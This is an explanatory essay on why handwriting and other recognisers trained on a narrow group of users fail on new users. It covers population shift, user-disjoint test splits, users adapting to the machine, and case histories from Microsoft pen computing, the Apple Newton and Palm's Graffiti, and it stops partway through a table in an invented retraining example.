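# Why recognition systems trained on a narrow group of users fail on new users

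## What it means for a recogniser to work for new users

A recogniser is a program that turns a person's handwriting, speech or muscle signals into text or commands. An early one, from Bell Labs in 1952, identified spoken digits by comparing each sound with ten stored patterns specific to a single speaker. It was right 97% to 99% of the time for that speaker, according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), but this figure doesn't measure how well it would have worked for anyone else.

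Developers now train recognisers on samples from many people, but a recogniser can still work well for the people who built it or supplied its training samples and badly for a new user, meaning someone who supplied no training data and has had no practice with it. This difference has two causes, which people often confuse. The training group may write or speak differently from later users. Long-term users may also change how they write or speak to suit the recogniser, which would explain part of its success with them. Separating these causes requires a few definitions, mostly from statistics.

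### Learning from labelled samples

To build a handwriting recogniser, developers collect images of characters and label each image $x$ with the character $y$ that the writer meant. The recogniser is a function $f$ that maps $x$ to a guess $f(x)$, and training adjusts the numbers inside $f$ until the guesses match the labels on as many of the collected samples as possible. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) distinguishes two quantities. The empirical risk is the average error on the collected samples. The risk is the average error over the whole distribution that the samples came from, which nobody can compute directly because nobody has all the cases. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap.

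Developers estimate the risk from held-out samples, which they keep out of training, much as pollsters estimate public opinion from a sample of voters. Suppose $f$ misreads 2% of 10,000 held-out characters. If those characters are independent draws from the same distribution as the characters that the recogniser will be used on, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98 / 10{,}000}$, about 0.14 percentage points, and the true rate almost certainly lies between 1.5% and 2.5%. The calculation depends on that assumption, which statisticians call i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed. Ten thousand characters from office clerks give a precise estimate of the error rate on clerks' writing, but that estimate may be wrong for the residents of a retirement home. Hardt and Recht acknowledge that real sampling has many such pitfalls, and give the example of trying to draw a random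 sample of spoken English sentences. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2024) observe in *On the Generalization of Handwritten Text Recognition Models* that handwriting recognition research has mostly pursued lower error on standard test sets that come from the same source as the training data.

For single characters, the error rate is the share that the recogniser misreads. For running text, the recogniser can also drop or add characters, so researchers count the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the output into the correct text, and divide by the length of the correct text. This gives the character error rate if they count in characters and the word error rate if they count in words. Reading "1992" as "7992" gives a character error rate of 25%, because one character in four is wrong, and a word error rate of 100%, because the only word is wrong. In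 an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a speech recogniser made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion on a 13-word telephone utterance, for a word error rate of 76.9%. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors.

### First a user, then that user's samples

The simple i.i.d. picture leaves out the people. Characters reach a recogniser in batches, each batch from one hand, and two sevens by the same person resemble each other more than two sevens by strangers. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey of methods for training on data that stay on users' own devices, describe the sampling in two stages. First draw a user $u$ from a population $Q$. Then draw samples $(x, y)$ from $P_u$, the distribution of what that user writes and means. Each stage has its own average:

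$$R_u(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_u}\big[\text{loss}(f(x), y)\big], \qquad R(f;Q) = \mathbb{E}_{u\sim Q}\big[R_u(f)\big].$$

The loss is 1 for a misread character and 0 for a correct one. $R_u(f)$ is therefore the share of user $u$'s characters that the recogniser gets wrong, and $R(f;Q)$ is the average of those shares over the population. Every user counts equally in $R(f;Q)$, whereas an error rate computed on everyone's characters pooled together gives more weight to users who wrote more.

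A single recogniser's error rate can vary widely between users, as this invented example shows. Each user writes only the digits 1 and 7, equally often, in one of three styles. Five people from population $Q$ supply the training samples, and all five happen to write in the plain style. After training, $f$ reads a bare vertical stroke as 1, an angled shape as 7 and an angled shape with a crossbar as 4. It also misreads 2% of the digits it would otherwise get right, because of sloppy strokes.

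| Style | The user's 1 | The user's 7 | $R_u(f)$ | Share of $Q$ | Share of $Q'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | bare stroke | angle, no bar | 2% | 90% | 40% |
| Crossed | bare stroke | angle with bar | 51% | 10% | 40% |
| Flagged | angle, no bar | angle with bar | 100% | 0% | 20% |

On new samples from the five known users, the error is 2%. On new users from the same population, $Q$, it is $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 51 = 6.9\%$. On users from the second population, $Q'$, it is $0.4 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 51 + 0.2 \times 100 = 41.2\%$. If the error on the training samples was 1%, the 41.2% consists of 1 point of training error, 1 point from the step to new samples, 4.9 points from the step to new users and 34.3 points from the step to another population. That final step is a population shift, a difference between the user population in training and the one in use. The averages also hide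 differences between users. In $Q$, nine in ten users have an error of 2%, while one in ten has an error of 51% and can hardly use the recogniser.

Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, measured the two middle steps on real data. They held out all the data from some people (20%, in their illustration) and some of the samples from everyone else. This gave them three groups: training samples, new samples from known users, and samples from new users. On handwritten digits, their recogniser's error rate was 0.0% on training samples, 0.4% on new samples from known writers and 1.1% on new writers. New writers therefore met nearly three times as many errors as known writers, although accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 98.9%. When letters were included, the two error rates were 13.7% and 14.6%, so the gap was small relative to the overall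 error rate. In both tests the new writers came from the same collection as the known ones, so the results don't measure the effect of population shift.

### Unfamiliar shapes and shared shapes

The recogniser fails on the crossed and flagged styles for different reasons. The training data contain no crossed sevens. Everyone in the example who writes that shape means 7, so the recogniser could learn the right reading if it had samples. Kairouz and colleagues call this feature distribution skew, or covariate shift, in which the frequencies of the shapes, $P_u(x)$, vary between users but the meaning of a given shape, $P_u(y \mid x)$, is the same for all of them. Their example is people who write the same words with different slant and stroke width.

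The flagged 1 has the same shape as a plain 7, so one person may write a 1 that looks like another person's 7. The meaning of the shape, $P_u(y \mid x)$, then changes from user to user, which the survey calls concept shift. Handwriting researchers encounter this in practice. *Towards Writing Style Adaptation in Handwriting Recognition* (Kohút, Hradiš and Kišš, 2023) notes that some characters may be unreadable to anyone who does not know who wrote them.

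More samples from the same five people help with neither problem. Their next thousand sevens will also lack a crossbar, and each one will make the recogniser associate the angled shape more strongly with 7. The remedy for the crossed seven is more people. In $Q$, the chance that a random training group contains nobody who crosses sevens is $0.9^5$, or 59%, for five people, and $0.9^{50}$, about half a percent, for fifty. A hundred characters from each of fifty people are therefore better training data than a thousand from each of five, although both collections hold 5,000 characters. Yuan and colleagues found this effect with real digits. They kept the total amount of training data fixed and spread it over more writers, from 5% of the writers with 128 samples each to 80% with 8 each, and accuracy rose for both new and known writers. In the example, flagged writers also benefit, because their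 7 has the same crossbar. Once the recogniser has learned the crossed seven from people in $Q$, its error on flagged writers falls from 100% to 51%, and its error in $Q'$ from 41.2% to 11.8%. It still misreads every flagged 1, because nobody in $Q$ writes a 1 that way.

Even if the developers collect samples from thousands of people in $Q'$, the error gets no lower than 11.8%, because $f$ takes only the image as input and must give the angled shape a single label. If $f$ reads the shape as 7, it misreads every 1 by a flagged writer. If it reads the shape as 1, it misreads every 7 by a plain writer, and the error rises to 21.6% because plain writers are twice as common. Reducing the error further requires information about the writer, which might come from samples the writer has given earlier or from the rest of the page, where a crossed seven would show that the writer is crossed or flagged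 rather than plain. Kairouz and colleagues make the same distinction. They say that a single model for everybody may suit the case of unfamiliar shapes, but that some form of personalisation may be essential when the same input carries different labels.

A user-dependent recogniser, such as the one at Bell Labs, trains on one person's samples and serves that person. A user-independent recogniser applies the same $f$ to everyone. Recogniser adaptation starts with a user-independent recogniser and adjusts it to one user with samples from that user. Researchers also use "writer-dependent" to describe a kind of test. When Kohút and colleagues report results in a writer-dependent scenario, they mean that the writers in the test also had lines in the training set.

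### Keeping people apart in the data

The error a test measures depends on how its designers split the data. If they shuffle all the samples and hold some out at random, nearly everyone in the test set is also in the training set, so the result estimates the error for known users. To estimate $R(f;Q)$, they need a user-disjoint split, in which no person appears in both sets.

In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) compared shuffled and user-disjoint splits on phone-sensor recordings of 30 people. A program had to identify whether each person was sitting, standing, lying down, walking or using stairs. With shuffled records, its error was about 2%, even when the data came from only two people. With a user-disjoint split, the error was 27% for two people and fell to between 7% and 9% with all 30. The shuffled test therefore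 understated the error by a factor of three or more, and it didn't show that adding people would help. They explain the mechanism with an imaginary diagnosis of Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is close to useless for diagnosing a fifth person. But if ten records from each of the four are shuffled, a program scores 100%, because 0.4 metres per second identifies one particular healthy person. Almost half of the clinical studies in their review had split the data this way.

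Old manuscripts give a starker example, where each manuscript corresponds to a user. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) describes a model that names the type of script on a page. With the model, dataset and training budget fixed, accuracy was 97% on new pages of manuscripts from the training set, 54% on other manuscripts, and 39% on the dataset's official test set, which also consists of unseen manuscripts. Some of the 97% accuracy comes from cues other than script. On patches without any writing, the model still named the right class 73% of the time if other pages of the manuscript had been in training, and 25% if they had not. Blank patches cannot explain the whole gap in accuracy, because it remained after the researchers removed them. The researchers could not establish what else identifies a manuscript to the model.

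For a recogniser meant for new users, the relevant error is the one measured with a user-disjoint split, even though it is higher. Little, a reviewer of the Saeb paper, argues in Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, that this error is too high when each person's data form a separate cluster. Splitting by person then gives the two sides different distributions, so the training set lacks patterns the test requires. That would be a fault if the later data came from the same people, but with new users the recogniser will face patterns missing from its training data in use as well. Varoquaux, the other reviewer, takes roughly this view, that the data should be split by person if the program will be used on new people, and by time if it will follow the same person into the future.

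Little's other points are harder to answer. When the test includes few people, the estimate varies widely depending on who they are. And if all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than the patients, a program can score well by detecting age instead of illness, and a split by person will not reveal this. A recogniser has the same problem when all its data come from one workplace. A user-disjoint split then estimates $R(f;Q)$ for the people who work there, but $R(f;Q')$ for the public could have almost any value.

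### Recorded tests and live tests

All the tests so far used recordings. In an open-loop test, the recogniser processes samples from people who saw none of its output. In a closed-loop test, a person uses the recogniser live, sees its output and can respond by writing the word again, slowing down or changing the shape of a 7. In the second stage of sampling, $P_u$ is then no longer a fixed property of the user, because what the user writes next depends on $f$'s output for the last attempt. A lasting change in the user's writing that comes from this feedback and makes the recogniser's task easier is adaptation to the machine, whether or not the person notices it.

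A recogniser's results on recorded data (open-loop) can be a poor guide to its results in live use (closed-loop). *Less is more*, a study of people steering a cursor through a brain–computer interface, found no correlation (r = −0.03) between how faithfully the decoding program reproduced recorded movements and how many targets users hit. *Effect of User Practice on Prosthetic Finger Control* cites earlier work on wrist control in which three algorithms differed in accuracy on recorded muscle signals but performed about equally in live use, and suggests that people correct for the program's errors as they go. Someone steering a cursor can make such corrections many times a second, but someone whose handwriting is converted to text after each word has fewer chances, so recordings are probably a better guide to live performance in handwriting recognition.

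The results of live tests also depend on how much practice the participants have had. Kaifosh and Reardon (2025), in *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction*, tested a wristband that reads muscle signals on people with no meaningful experience of such a device. The first block of trials was practice, with a supervisor giving advice such as "write more continuously", and participants improved as the trials went on. A score from the later blocks therefore describes people who have had some minutes of instruction. It may be accurate for a customer in the second week but overstate how well the recogniser works in the first five minutes. The extreme case is a developer who tests the recogniser every day and whose own handwriting is in its training set. You can't tell from his error rate alone how much the recogniser has learned his handwriting and how much he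 has adapted his handwriting to the recogniser.

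## Microsoft's pen computers: a recogniser tested by its own developers

Bill Gates describes developers who tested their own handwriting recogniser in *The Road Ahead* (1995), a book on the future of computing written with Nathan Myhrvold and Peter Rinearson. Microsoft had spent some years on pen computers, whose users write on the screen with a stylus. Gates admits he had been too optimistic about how soon software would read the handwriting of a broad range of people. He explains the difficulty with two short stories, which bit-tech's *Handwriting recognition* reproduces.

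In one story, the software worked quite well when the team tested it, but new users kept having trouble. The team then discovered that its members had unintentionally been writing more neatly than usual. "We were adapting to the machine rather than the other way around," Gates writes. In the other story, the team thought it had a working program, but it failed when they demonstrated it to Gates. Everyone on the project was right-handed, and the program, which analysed the strokes in the writing, couldn't interpret those of Gates, who is left-handed.

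Both teams had tested on themselves, but they made different mistakes. The neat writers had adapted to the machine by changing their handwriting, and their own error rate would have risen if they had gone back to their usual hand. The right-handers' problem was a population shift, because even their most natural writing would have lacked the strokes that a left-handed person makes. This is also an easy mistake to make, since about one person in ten is left-handed and a random group of ten people has no left-hander about 35% of the time.

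Gates gives no numbers or dates, and his only description of the software is the remark about strokes. He was writing for a general audience, and Rinearson told GeekWire (2025) that Gates thought of his mother as the typical reader. Gates also reports no test of the two explanations. He presumably had less practice with the program than the team did, so part of the failure at the demonstration may have come from his writing less carefully than they had. Having a right-handed visitor try the program at the same meeting would have helped settle this. Similarly, some of the new users in the other story may have had trouble because of unfamiliar letter shapes, however neatly they wrote.

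The product Microsoft eventually sold is at least consistent with both stories. The pen team started work in 1988, and Microsoft (1992) announced the release of Windows for Pen Computing on April 7, 1992. *Microsoft Windows for Pen Computing Programmer's Reference* (Ward and Liffick, 1992) describes the recogniser as one for "neatly hand-printed characters". Its developers knew this and would have printed neatly, while a customer jotting down a phone number might not. Gates doesn't identify the programs in his stories, so they may have been early versions of this recogniser or something else.

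### The same letter from different strokes

A recogniser can work from a finished image of the writing, as it must with a scanned page, or from the movements of the pen. A pen computer records these movements as a sequence of points in the order the pen reached them. Plotting the points recovers the image, but the sequence also preserves the number, order and direction of the strokes. According to *Microsoft Previews PenWindows* (1991), a pre-release trade report from Pen-Based Computing, Microsoft's recogniser used stroke order and pen speed as well as the image. It compared each character with stored examples, called prototypes. To save time, it compressed characters from perhaps 90 points to ten or fewer.

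Many people write a 5 in two strokes, adding the top bar last, and an S in one. A program that counts strokes can therefore tell a rounded 5 from an angular S even when the images are nearly identical, but only for users who write this way.

The crossbar of a t shows how left-handed writing can go wrong. Right-handed people usually draw it from left to right. Many left-handed people draw it from right to left, because a left hand moving rightwards pushes the pen instead of pulling it. The bar looks the same on paper. Now imagine a program much simpler than Microsoft's, which stores a right-hander's crossbar as five points, $p_1 = (0,5)$, $p_2 = (1,5)$ and so on up to $p_5 = (4,5)$. It compares a new stroke $q$ with this prototype by the average distance between corresponding points:

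$$d(p, q) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \lVert p_i - q_i \rVert.$$

If a right-hander draws the bar one unit too low, the distance is 1. If a left-hander draws it in exactly the right place but from the other end, the distance is $(4 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 4)/5 = 2.4$. The program therefore rates a correctly placed crossbar as a worse match than a misplaced one. A recogniser that worked from the image would find no difference between the left-hander's bar and the prototype.

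Like the crossed seven, the left-hander's stroke is unfamiliar rather than ambiguous, so adding samples from left-handed people would fix the problem. The programmers could also compare every stroke in both directions and keep the smaller distance, but then the recogniser could no longer use direction to help identify other characters.

Handedness is only one source of such differences. Microsoft's *Recognizing Improvements in Windows 7 Handwriting*, a 2009 post by a program manager on the handwriting team, shows the word "black" as three volunteers wrote it. Two of them used five strokes and the third used four. The third wrote "ck" in one stroke, while the first used three.

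### Splitting the gap between the team and new users

In Gates's telling, each failure has one cause. In most real tests both causes would act at once, and an invented example shows how to separate them. Suppose a recogniser has an error rate of 3% when the team writes carefully, 8% when the team writes naturally and 20% when new users write naturally. A company that compares its own tests with its customers' experience sees only the 3% and the 20%. The middle figure divides the 17-point gap:

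$$20 - 3 = \underbrace{(8 - 3)}_{\text{adaptation}} + \underbrace{(20 - 8)}_{\text{population}} = 5 + 12.$$

The recogniser's error rate was 3% when its developers wrote neatly, 8% when they wrote naturally, and 20% when other people wrote naturally. If the developers had tested it with their natural handwriting, they would have found 5 of the 17 percentage points of extra error. They would have needed to test it on other people to find the other 12.

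The example leaves out the error rate of new users who write carefully. If that rate is 15%, careful writing lowers the error rate by 5 points in both groups, and the 17-point gap divides in only one way, with 5 points due to care and 12 to the difference between the groups. If it is 9%, careful writing lowers new users' error rate by 11 points, and the groups differ by only 6 points when everyone writes carefully. The same gap is then 5 plus 12 if the effect of care is measured among developers, and 11 plus 6 if it is measured among new users. Statisticians call this an interaction. It would not be surprising here, because neatness may matter most for people whose letters are already far from the prototypes.

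If the team's samples helped to train the recogniser, the 12-point gap also includes the effect of moving from users it was trained on to new ones. Testing colleagues from another department, who had supplied no samples and had no practice with the recogniser, could measure this effect. If their error rate was 11%, this effect would account for 3 of the 12 points and the population shift for the other 9.

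To get such figures, a company would have to freeze one version of the recogniser, record everyone's pen strokes on the same text and run the recordings through that version. The 3% would come from the team's ordinary test sessions, and the 20% from an open-loop test on outsiders with no practice.

The 8% figure is the hardest to get. Gates's team didn't know it was writing neatly, so asking it to write naturally might have changed little. A better approach would be to have the team copy the text with the recogniser switched off, as if for some other purpose, or to find samples from before its members joined the project. Those samples should come from the same kind of screen, since writing on glass may itself change a person's handwriting.

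The number of people limits the precision more than the number of characters does. If error rates vary between new users with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average over 25 users has a standard error of $15/\sqrt{25} = 3$ points, however much each person writes. The adaptation part is easier to estimate precisely because it compares two samples from the same person. A random group of 25 would include only two or three left-handed people, too few to estimate their error rate usefully, so the company would have to recruit more of them deliberately. Gates reports none of these measurements.

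### Tens of thousands of writers

Ten years after Windows for Pen Computing, Microsoft made a larger attempt with the Tablet PC, a full notebook computer with a pen. Microsoft (2002) promised that the recogniser would work right away with any user because the company had studied and stored a large number of handwriting samples, though it didn't disclose how many people had supplied them. Alex Gounares, the lead software architect, was more careful. He said that recognition was a statistical process and would work really well for some users and not so well for others. His rule of thumb was that if you can't read your own writing, the computer can't either. But a computer may also fail on writing that people can read, as the program at the demonstration did with Gates's handwriting, which his colleagues could presumably read.

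In Hardcore Software's *072. Notes on Tablet PC Innovation*, Steven Sinofsky, a Microsoft executive at the time, recalls that the recogniser was perhaps 90 to 95 percent accurate, which he calls "almost useful". This is a rough figure from memory, and as an average it may hide lower accuracy for the unlucky users Gounares had in mind.

Sinofsky also remembers the recogniser as matching pen movements against a library of samples, much as the 1991 design did. Pittman (2007), in *Handwriting Recognition*, describes the Tablet PC's recogniser as a time-delay neural network that works with a lexicon. Pittman was writing at Microsoft while the product was on sale, so his description is probably more reliable. Such a network uses neighbouring pieces of ink to help estimate which letter each piece belongs to, and the lexicon then favours letter sequences that form real words. A neural network still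 depends on its training samples to cover the strokes people make.

The best figure for the number of writers dates from 2009, when Microsoft said it was collecting millions of words and characters from tens of thousands of writers around the world. This total covers all languages and doesn't show how many people contributed handwriting for the first Tablet PC. Windows Vista had 12 handwriting recognisers and Windows 7 was due to add at least six languages, so the average was perhaps a few thousand people per language. Even a thousand people would normally include about a hundred left-handers.

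Two of the rules for this collection address the problems in Gates's stories. Recruiters balanced the volunteers for left-handedness, along with gender, age and educational background. Supervisors told the volunteers to treat the tablet like paper and to copy the text in their own style, so that someone who normally wrote in big, curvy strokes would also do so in the laboratory. It is unclear whether the company adopted these rules because of the early failures.

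Microsoft also found that people learn to write differently in different countries, even in the UK and the US, so adding a new dictionary to one country's recogniser did not make it a good recogniser for another. The developers often tried to enlarge a training set with samples from other languages, but stroke order and letter shapes sometimes differed too much for this to work.

The test team kept part of the collection as a "blind" set that the developers could not train on. This was clearly better than developers testing with their own handwriting, but the post gives no error rates from the blind set, for left-handers or anyone else. It is also unclear whether one volunteer's samples could end up in both the training and blind sets. If they did, the test measured error on people whose handwriting was already in the training data, the same fault that Saeb and colleagues found in many clinical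 studies.

A test on stored samples is also open-loop, so Microsoft needed other ways to learn about live use. Vista users could report a misread word along with its correction, and they sent about 2,000 such reports a week. The reports revealed particular weaknesses in the recogniser but couldn't give an error rate, because nobody reported the words it read correctly. They also missed people who had given up on the pen. Some users complained in comments under the post. One heavy user wrote that the Windows 7 recogniser kept revising words it had already read correctly, for instance turning "am using" into "amusing". This user had become good at fixing misread words in earlier versions but now had to rewrite longer passages.

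Vista also had a feature called personalisation, which adapted the recogniser to its user. Users copied sentences or supplied samples of characters that the recogniser had misread, and the recogniser trained on them. Another commenter had learned some years earlier to write a curly L instead of their normal one, because a pocket computer recognised it better. After reading the post, the commenter completed about half of the personalisation exercises. If those samples also contained curly Ls, Vista's recogniser was learning a letter shape that the commenter had adopted only to suit the pocket computer.

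## Pen users who learn to write for the machine: the 1992 experiments, Newton and Graffiti

Experiments at Georgia Tech provide figures for how well a recogniser performs as people learn to write for it. In *On Handwriting Recognition System Performance*, Santos, Baltzer and colleagues (1992) reported six experiments with 128 people. They tested a rule-based recogniser, which compares writing with templates of each character instead of learning from samples. For novices writing on a lined display, the format people liked best, it recognised 57% of characters on average. With training, continuous feedback on the results and about ten minutes of use, the average was 90.6%. After three hours of interrupted use, and with incentives for good performance, the average was 96.8%.

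The error rate was therefore 43% for the novices and 3.2% after three hours. If errors on different letters are independent, the recogniser would get 6% of the novices' five-letter words entirely right, compared with 61% after ten minutes and 85% after three hours.

Each change helped people in a different way. In training, they learned what kind of writing the recogniser accepted. Feedback showed them which characters had failed, so they could try another shape, and practice gave them time to find one that worked. Incentives gave them a reason to keep writing carefully. The display may have changed as well, because MacKenzie and Chang (1999) report in *A Performance Comparison of Two Handwriting Recognizers* that the 96.8% was measured with a grid, where each character has its own box.

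The grid matters because the recogniser had trouble with segmentation, which means deciding which strokes belong to the same character. A c followed closely by an l can look like a d. On a lined display the recogniser has to work out where each letter ends, but on a grid the user marks the end by moving to the next box. Santos and colleagues point out that published accuracy figures typically came from characters that were already separated, so those figures did not include segmentation errors.

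The recogniser didn't learn, so the rise of 39.8 percentage points must have come from the people and the conditions they wrote in. The three averages don't show how much came from each, because the tests behind them differed in several ways at once. Testing novices on a grid without feedback would show the effect of the boxes alone. Moving practised users back to the lined display, without incentives, would show how much of the improvement was a lasting change in their writing.

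Practice doesn't always have such a large effect. MacKenzie and Chang had 32 people print on a grid for an hour, using Microsoft's recogniser for Windows pen computers and a competing one from CIC. A click or a beep after each character told them whether the recogniser had read it correctly. Accuracy was between 87% and 93%, depending on the recogniser and on whether it allowed for capital letters. This was below what the developers claimed for first-time users. Over the hour people sped up from 16.1 to 17.9 words per minute, but accuracy rose only from 90% to 91%.

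These people had boxes and feedback from the start, so they may have made the easy improvements in the first few minutes. They also switched to a different recogniser or setting after each quarter of the test, which left little time to learn the quirks of any one. And some errors were hard to learn from. When Microsoft's recogniser allowed for capitals, it misread more than 95% of lowercase l's because it read a plain vertical line as a capital I, so writing the l more neatly would not have helped.

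Neither recogniser reached 97%, the accuracy that earlier research had found users would accept. Developers in the 1990s could try to reach it by improving recognition of ordinary writing, or by asking people to write in a way that recognisers could already read.

### Newton and ordinary printing

Apple tried to read ordinary handwriting with the Newton, a handheld computer that went on sale in 1993. Its original recogniser, licensed from the company ParaGraph, relied heavily on a limited vocabulary, and when it made a mistake it could produce a different word. O'Reilly's *Typing Without a Keyboard*, a chapter of a guide to a rival product, describes a Doonesbury comic strip in which a Newton turns a man's scrawl into "Egg freckles?" People at Apple called such substitutions the Doonesbury effect.

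In December 1995 Apple shipped a second recogniser, for printed letters only. Users had to lift the pen between letters but could otherwise print as they liked. The program formed many possible groupings of the strokes, and a neural network estimated the probability that each group was a given character. A search then chose the best reading of the whole phrase, using dictionaries and the sizes and positions of the letters. The same ink could be read as "dog" or "clog", depending on how the strokes were grouped. The program chose between such groupings only in this final search, so it didn't need boxes to separate the letters.

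Apple's engineers also tried to prepare the network for styles that were rare in the training data. During training, they made small random changes to each sample's slant, rotation and proportions, and they looked at some of the altered samples to check that they resembled natural variation. These changes can turn an upright m into a slanted or squat one, but they can't add a crossbar to a 7 or reverse the direction of a stroke, so a shape that nobody in the training group writes would still be missing from the training data.

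The engineers made the network spend most of its early training on samples it got wrong. They found no other way to get it to recognise shapes that were merely rare, such as a three-stroke 5 that only one training writer produced.

An early version of the recogniser was trained on samples from 45 people, and its character error rate on new samples from the same people was 13.9%. For three individuals, at least two of whom had particularly difficult handwriting, the rate was between 18% and 25%. Some extra training on each person's own samples reduced it to between 5% and 11%. Apple had planned to include this feature but left it out, at first because the Newton was short of memory.

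Newton users adapted their writing to the machine. Newton's second recogniser applied its dictionaries loosely, so a misread word often had just one wrong letter. Users could look back at their ink, see which letter had been misread and write it differently next time. The engineers considered this an advantage of the design.

They declined to give a general accuracy figure, but the informal figures they gave resemble the Georgia Tech results. Complete novices, writing with a metal pen on glass and without feedback, could have as few as 80% of their words read correctly. Reports from regular users suggested 97% to 98% accuracy, and people who printed neatly and knew the system could reach 100% if they took care. Practice may not explain the whole difference, because the novices had ambiguous instructions and some wrote cursive letters with large spaces between them.

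Apple's design lets people start at once with a skill they already have, and they benefit from any improvement to the recogniser without further effort. But it also makes recognition much harder, and Apple took two attempts to solve that problem tolerably well. People with unusual printing also have to work out for themselves what to change.

### Graffiti and a fixed alphabet

Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, decided to have users change how they wrote. He had already written a conventional recogniser for the GRiDPad, a 1989 tablet computer. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Jeff Hawkins* (2007), he says that everyone in the field was measuring "walk-up" accuracy, the accuracy for someone off the street who picks up the pen and writes. He thought good walk-up accuracy was impossible to achieve. He instead designed Graffiti, a simplified alphabet that users would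 have to learn. He reasoned that people spend months learning to type, so they might accept about 20 minutes of learning to write for a computer.

Each Graffiti letter is a single stroke, and lifting the pen ends the letter, so the recogniser doesn't have to separate the letters itself. A space is a line from left to right. *The Immediate Usability of Graffiti* (MacKenzie and Zhang, 1997) found that 21 of the 26 letters match an ordinary capital or small letter. The exceptions are A, F, K, Q and T.

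A fixed alphabet also removes ambiguities like that between a flagged 1 and a plain 7. In ordinary writing, one person's V may look like another's U, but Palm decided what each shape would mean and asked every user to learn the same rule.

MacKenzie and Zhang measured how quickly people learn these rules. They gave 25 university staff and students, none of whom had used a pen computer, one minute to study a chart of the alphabet. The participants then wrote the alphabet five times from memory. They took the same test again after practising for five minutes with the chart, and a third time a week later without further practice. The averages for all letters below are weighted by how often each letter occurs in English text.

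| Accuracy | After one minute with the chart | After five minutes of practice | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All letters, average | 85.5% | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| All letters, lowest participant | 64.4% | 86.2% | 81.3% |
| V | 36.0% | 92.0% | 80.8% |
| X | 47.2% | 96.0% | 78.4% |

At first Graffiti read more than half of all Vs as U, because it accepted only a particular form of the letter. Five minutes of practice fixed most of these problems. MacKenzie and Zhang describe retention a week later as complete, which is true of the average but not of every letter or person. Accuracy on V and X fell by more than ten points, but these letters are too rare in English to affect the weighted average much. One participant's accuracy fell from 97.0% to 81.3%.

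In an earlier experiment by MacKenzie and other colleagues, Microsoft's recogniser stayed about 92% accurate over a 20-minute session of ordinary printing. Graffiti therefore started less accurate than a recogniser for ordinary writing and became more accurate within minutes. The comparison is rough, because the participants were different and one group wrote phrases while the other wrote the alphabet.

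Speed took longer to acquire. In *Graffiti vs. Unistrokes* (Castellucci and MacKenzie, 2008), Graffiti users went from 4.0 to 11.4 words per minute over twenty sessions. People who printed ordinary letters for MacKenzie and Chang reached 16.1 in their first session, although they were told to ignore mistakes. *Comparing the Immediate Usability of Graffiti 2 and Virtual Keyboard* (Költringer and Grechenig) reports that novices also wrote significantly more slowly with Graffiti 2, a later version, than they typed on an on-screen keyboard. Graffiti remained fussy even for practised users. The trade column *Everything you wanted to know about Handwriting Recognition* (Propson, 2001) calls it as restrictive as a keyboard, since a space needs its own stroke and every punctuation mark needs two.

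The Pen Computing article *Jeff Hawkins* reports that Palm sold well over five million handhelds, so many people evidently put up with the Graffiti alphabet. But the sales are weak evidence that they preferred it, because the first model was also small and fast and cost less than half as much as earlier handhelds. Hawkins rejects the idea that Graffiti explained the model's success, and recalls that about half the company had wanted a keyboard instead.

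### How a recogniser changes the writing it receives

Both products changed how people wrote, Graffiti by design and the Newton as a side effect. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a theory of models that influence the data they are meant to predict. In one of its examples, a bank considers a borrower risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

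For handwriting, let $D(f)$ be the distribution of characters that people produce once they are used to recogniser $f$, and let $D(0)$ be the distribution before they have used any recogniser. The error rate of practised users is then

$$\text{Risk}(f, D(f)) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D(f)}\big[\text{loss}(f(x),y)\big].$$

Perdomo and colleagues call this quantity the performative risk. It depends on $f$ in two ways, because $f$ both reads the writing and influences it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, separate the two effects by comparing the error with that on a reference distribution. With $D(0)$ as the reference, the formula becomes

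$$\text{Risk}(f,D(f)) = \underbrace{\text{Risk}(f,D(0))}_{\text{new users' error}} + \underbrace{\text{Risk}(f,D(f)) - \text{Risk}(f,D(0))}_{\text{effect of adaptation}}.$$

A developer can reduce new users' error, which the survey calls learning, or get users to produce data that are easier to read, which it calls steering. For the Georgia Tech recogniser, the calculation is $3.2 = 43 - 39.8$, although the 39.8 points also include the effects of the incentives and probably the grid. For Graffiti after five minutes of practice, it is $3.1 = 14.5 - 11.4$. The 14.5% isn't the error on $D(0)$, because those participants had already spent a minute with the chart, and their error would probably have been higher without it.

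### Retraining on practised users

Suppose a company now retrains its recogniser on writing from its existing customers, most of whom have had practice. This can go wrong for new users, as an invented example shows. The recogniser has to distinguish a d, drawn as a bowl and a stem, from a c followed by an l. It reads "cl" if the gap between the two strokes is wider than a threshold $t$, and "d" otherwise. "d" and "cl" are equally common. New users leave an average gap of 1 mm within a d and 3 mm between c and l. Both gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and a negative gap means that the strokes overlap. The best threshold is the midpoint, 2 mm, which gives an error rate of 15.9%.

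With practice, users learn to leave wider gaps between letters, on average 2 mm more than the threshold, so the recogniser misreads only 2.3% of their c–l pairs. They still write d as before. With a threshold of 2 mm, their gaps average 4 mm and their overall error rate is 9.1%. When the company retrains the recogniser on their writing, the best threshold is 2.5 mm, the midpoint between 1 and 4 mm. Users then leave even wider gaps, and the company retrains it again.

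| Version | Threshold | Practised users' gap between c and l | Practised users' error | New users' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 mm | 4 mm | 9.1% | 15.9% |
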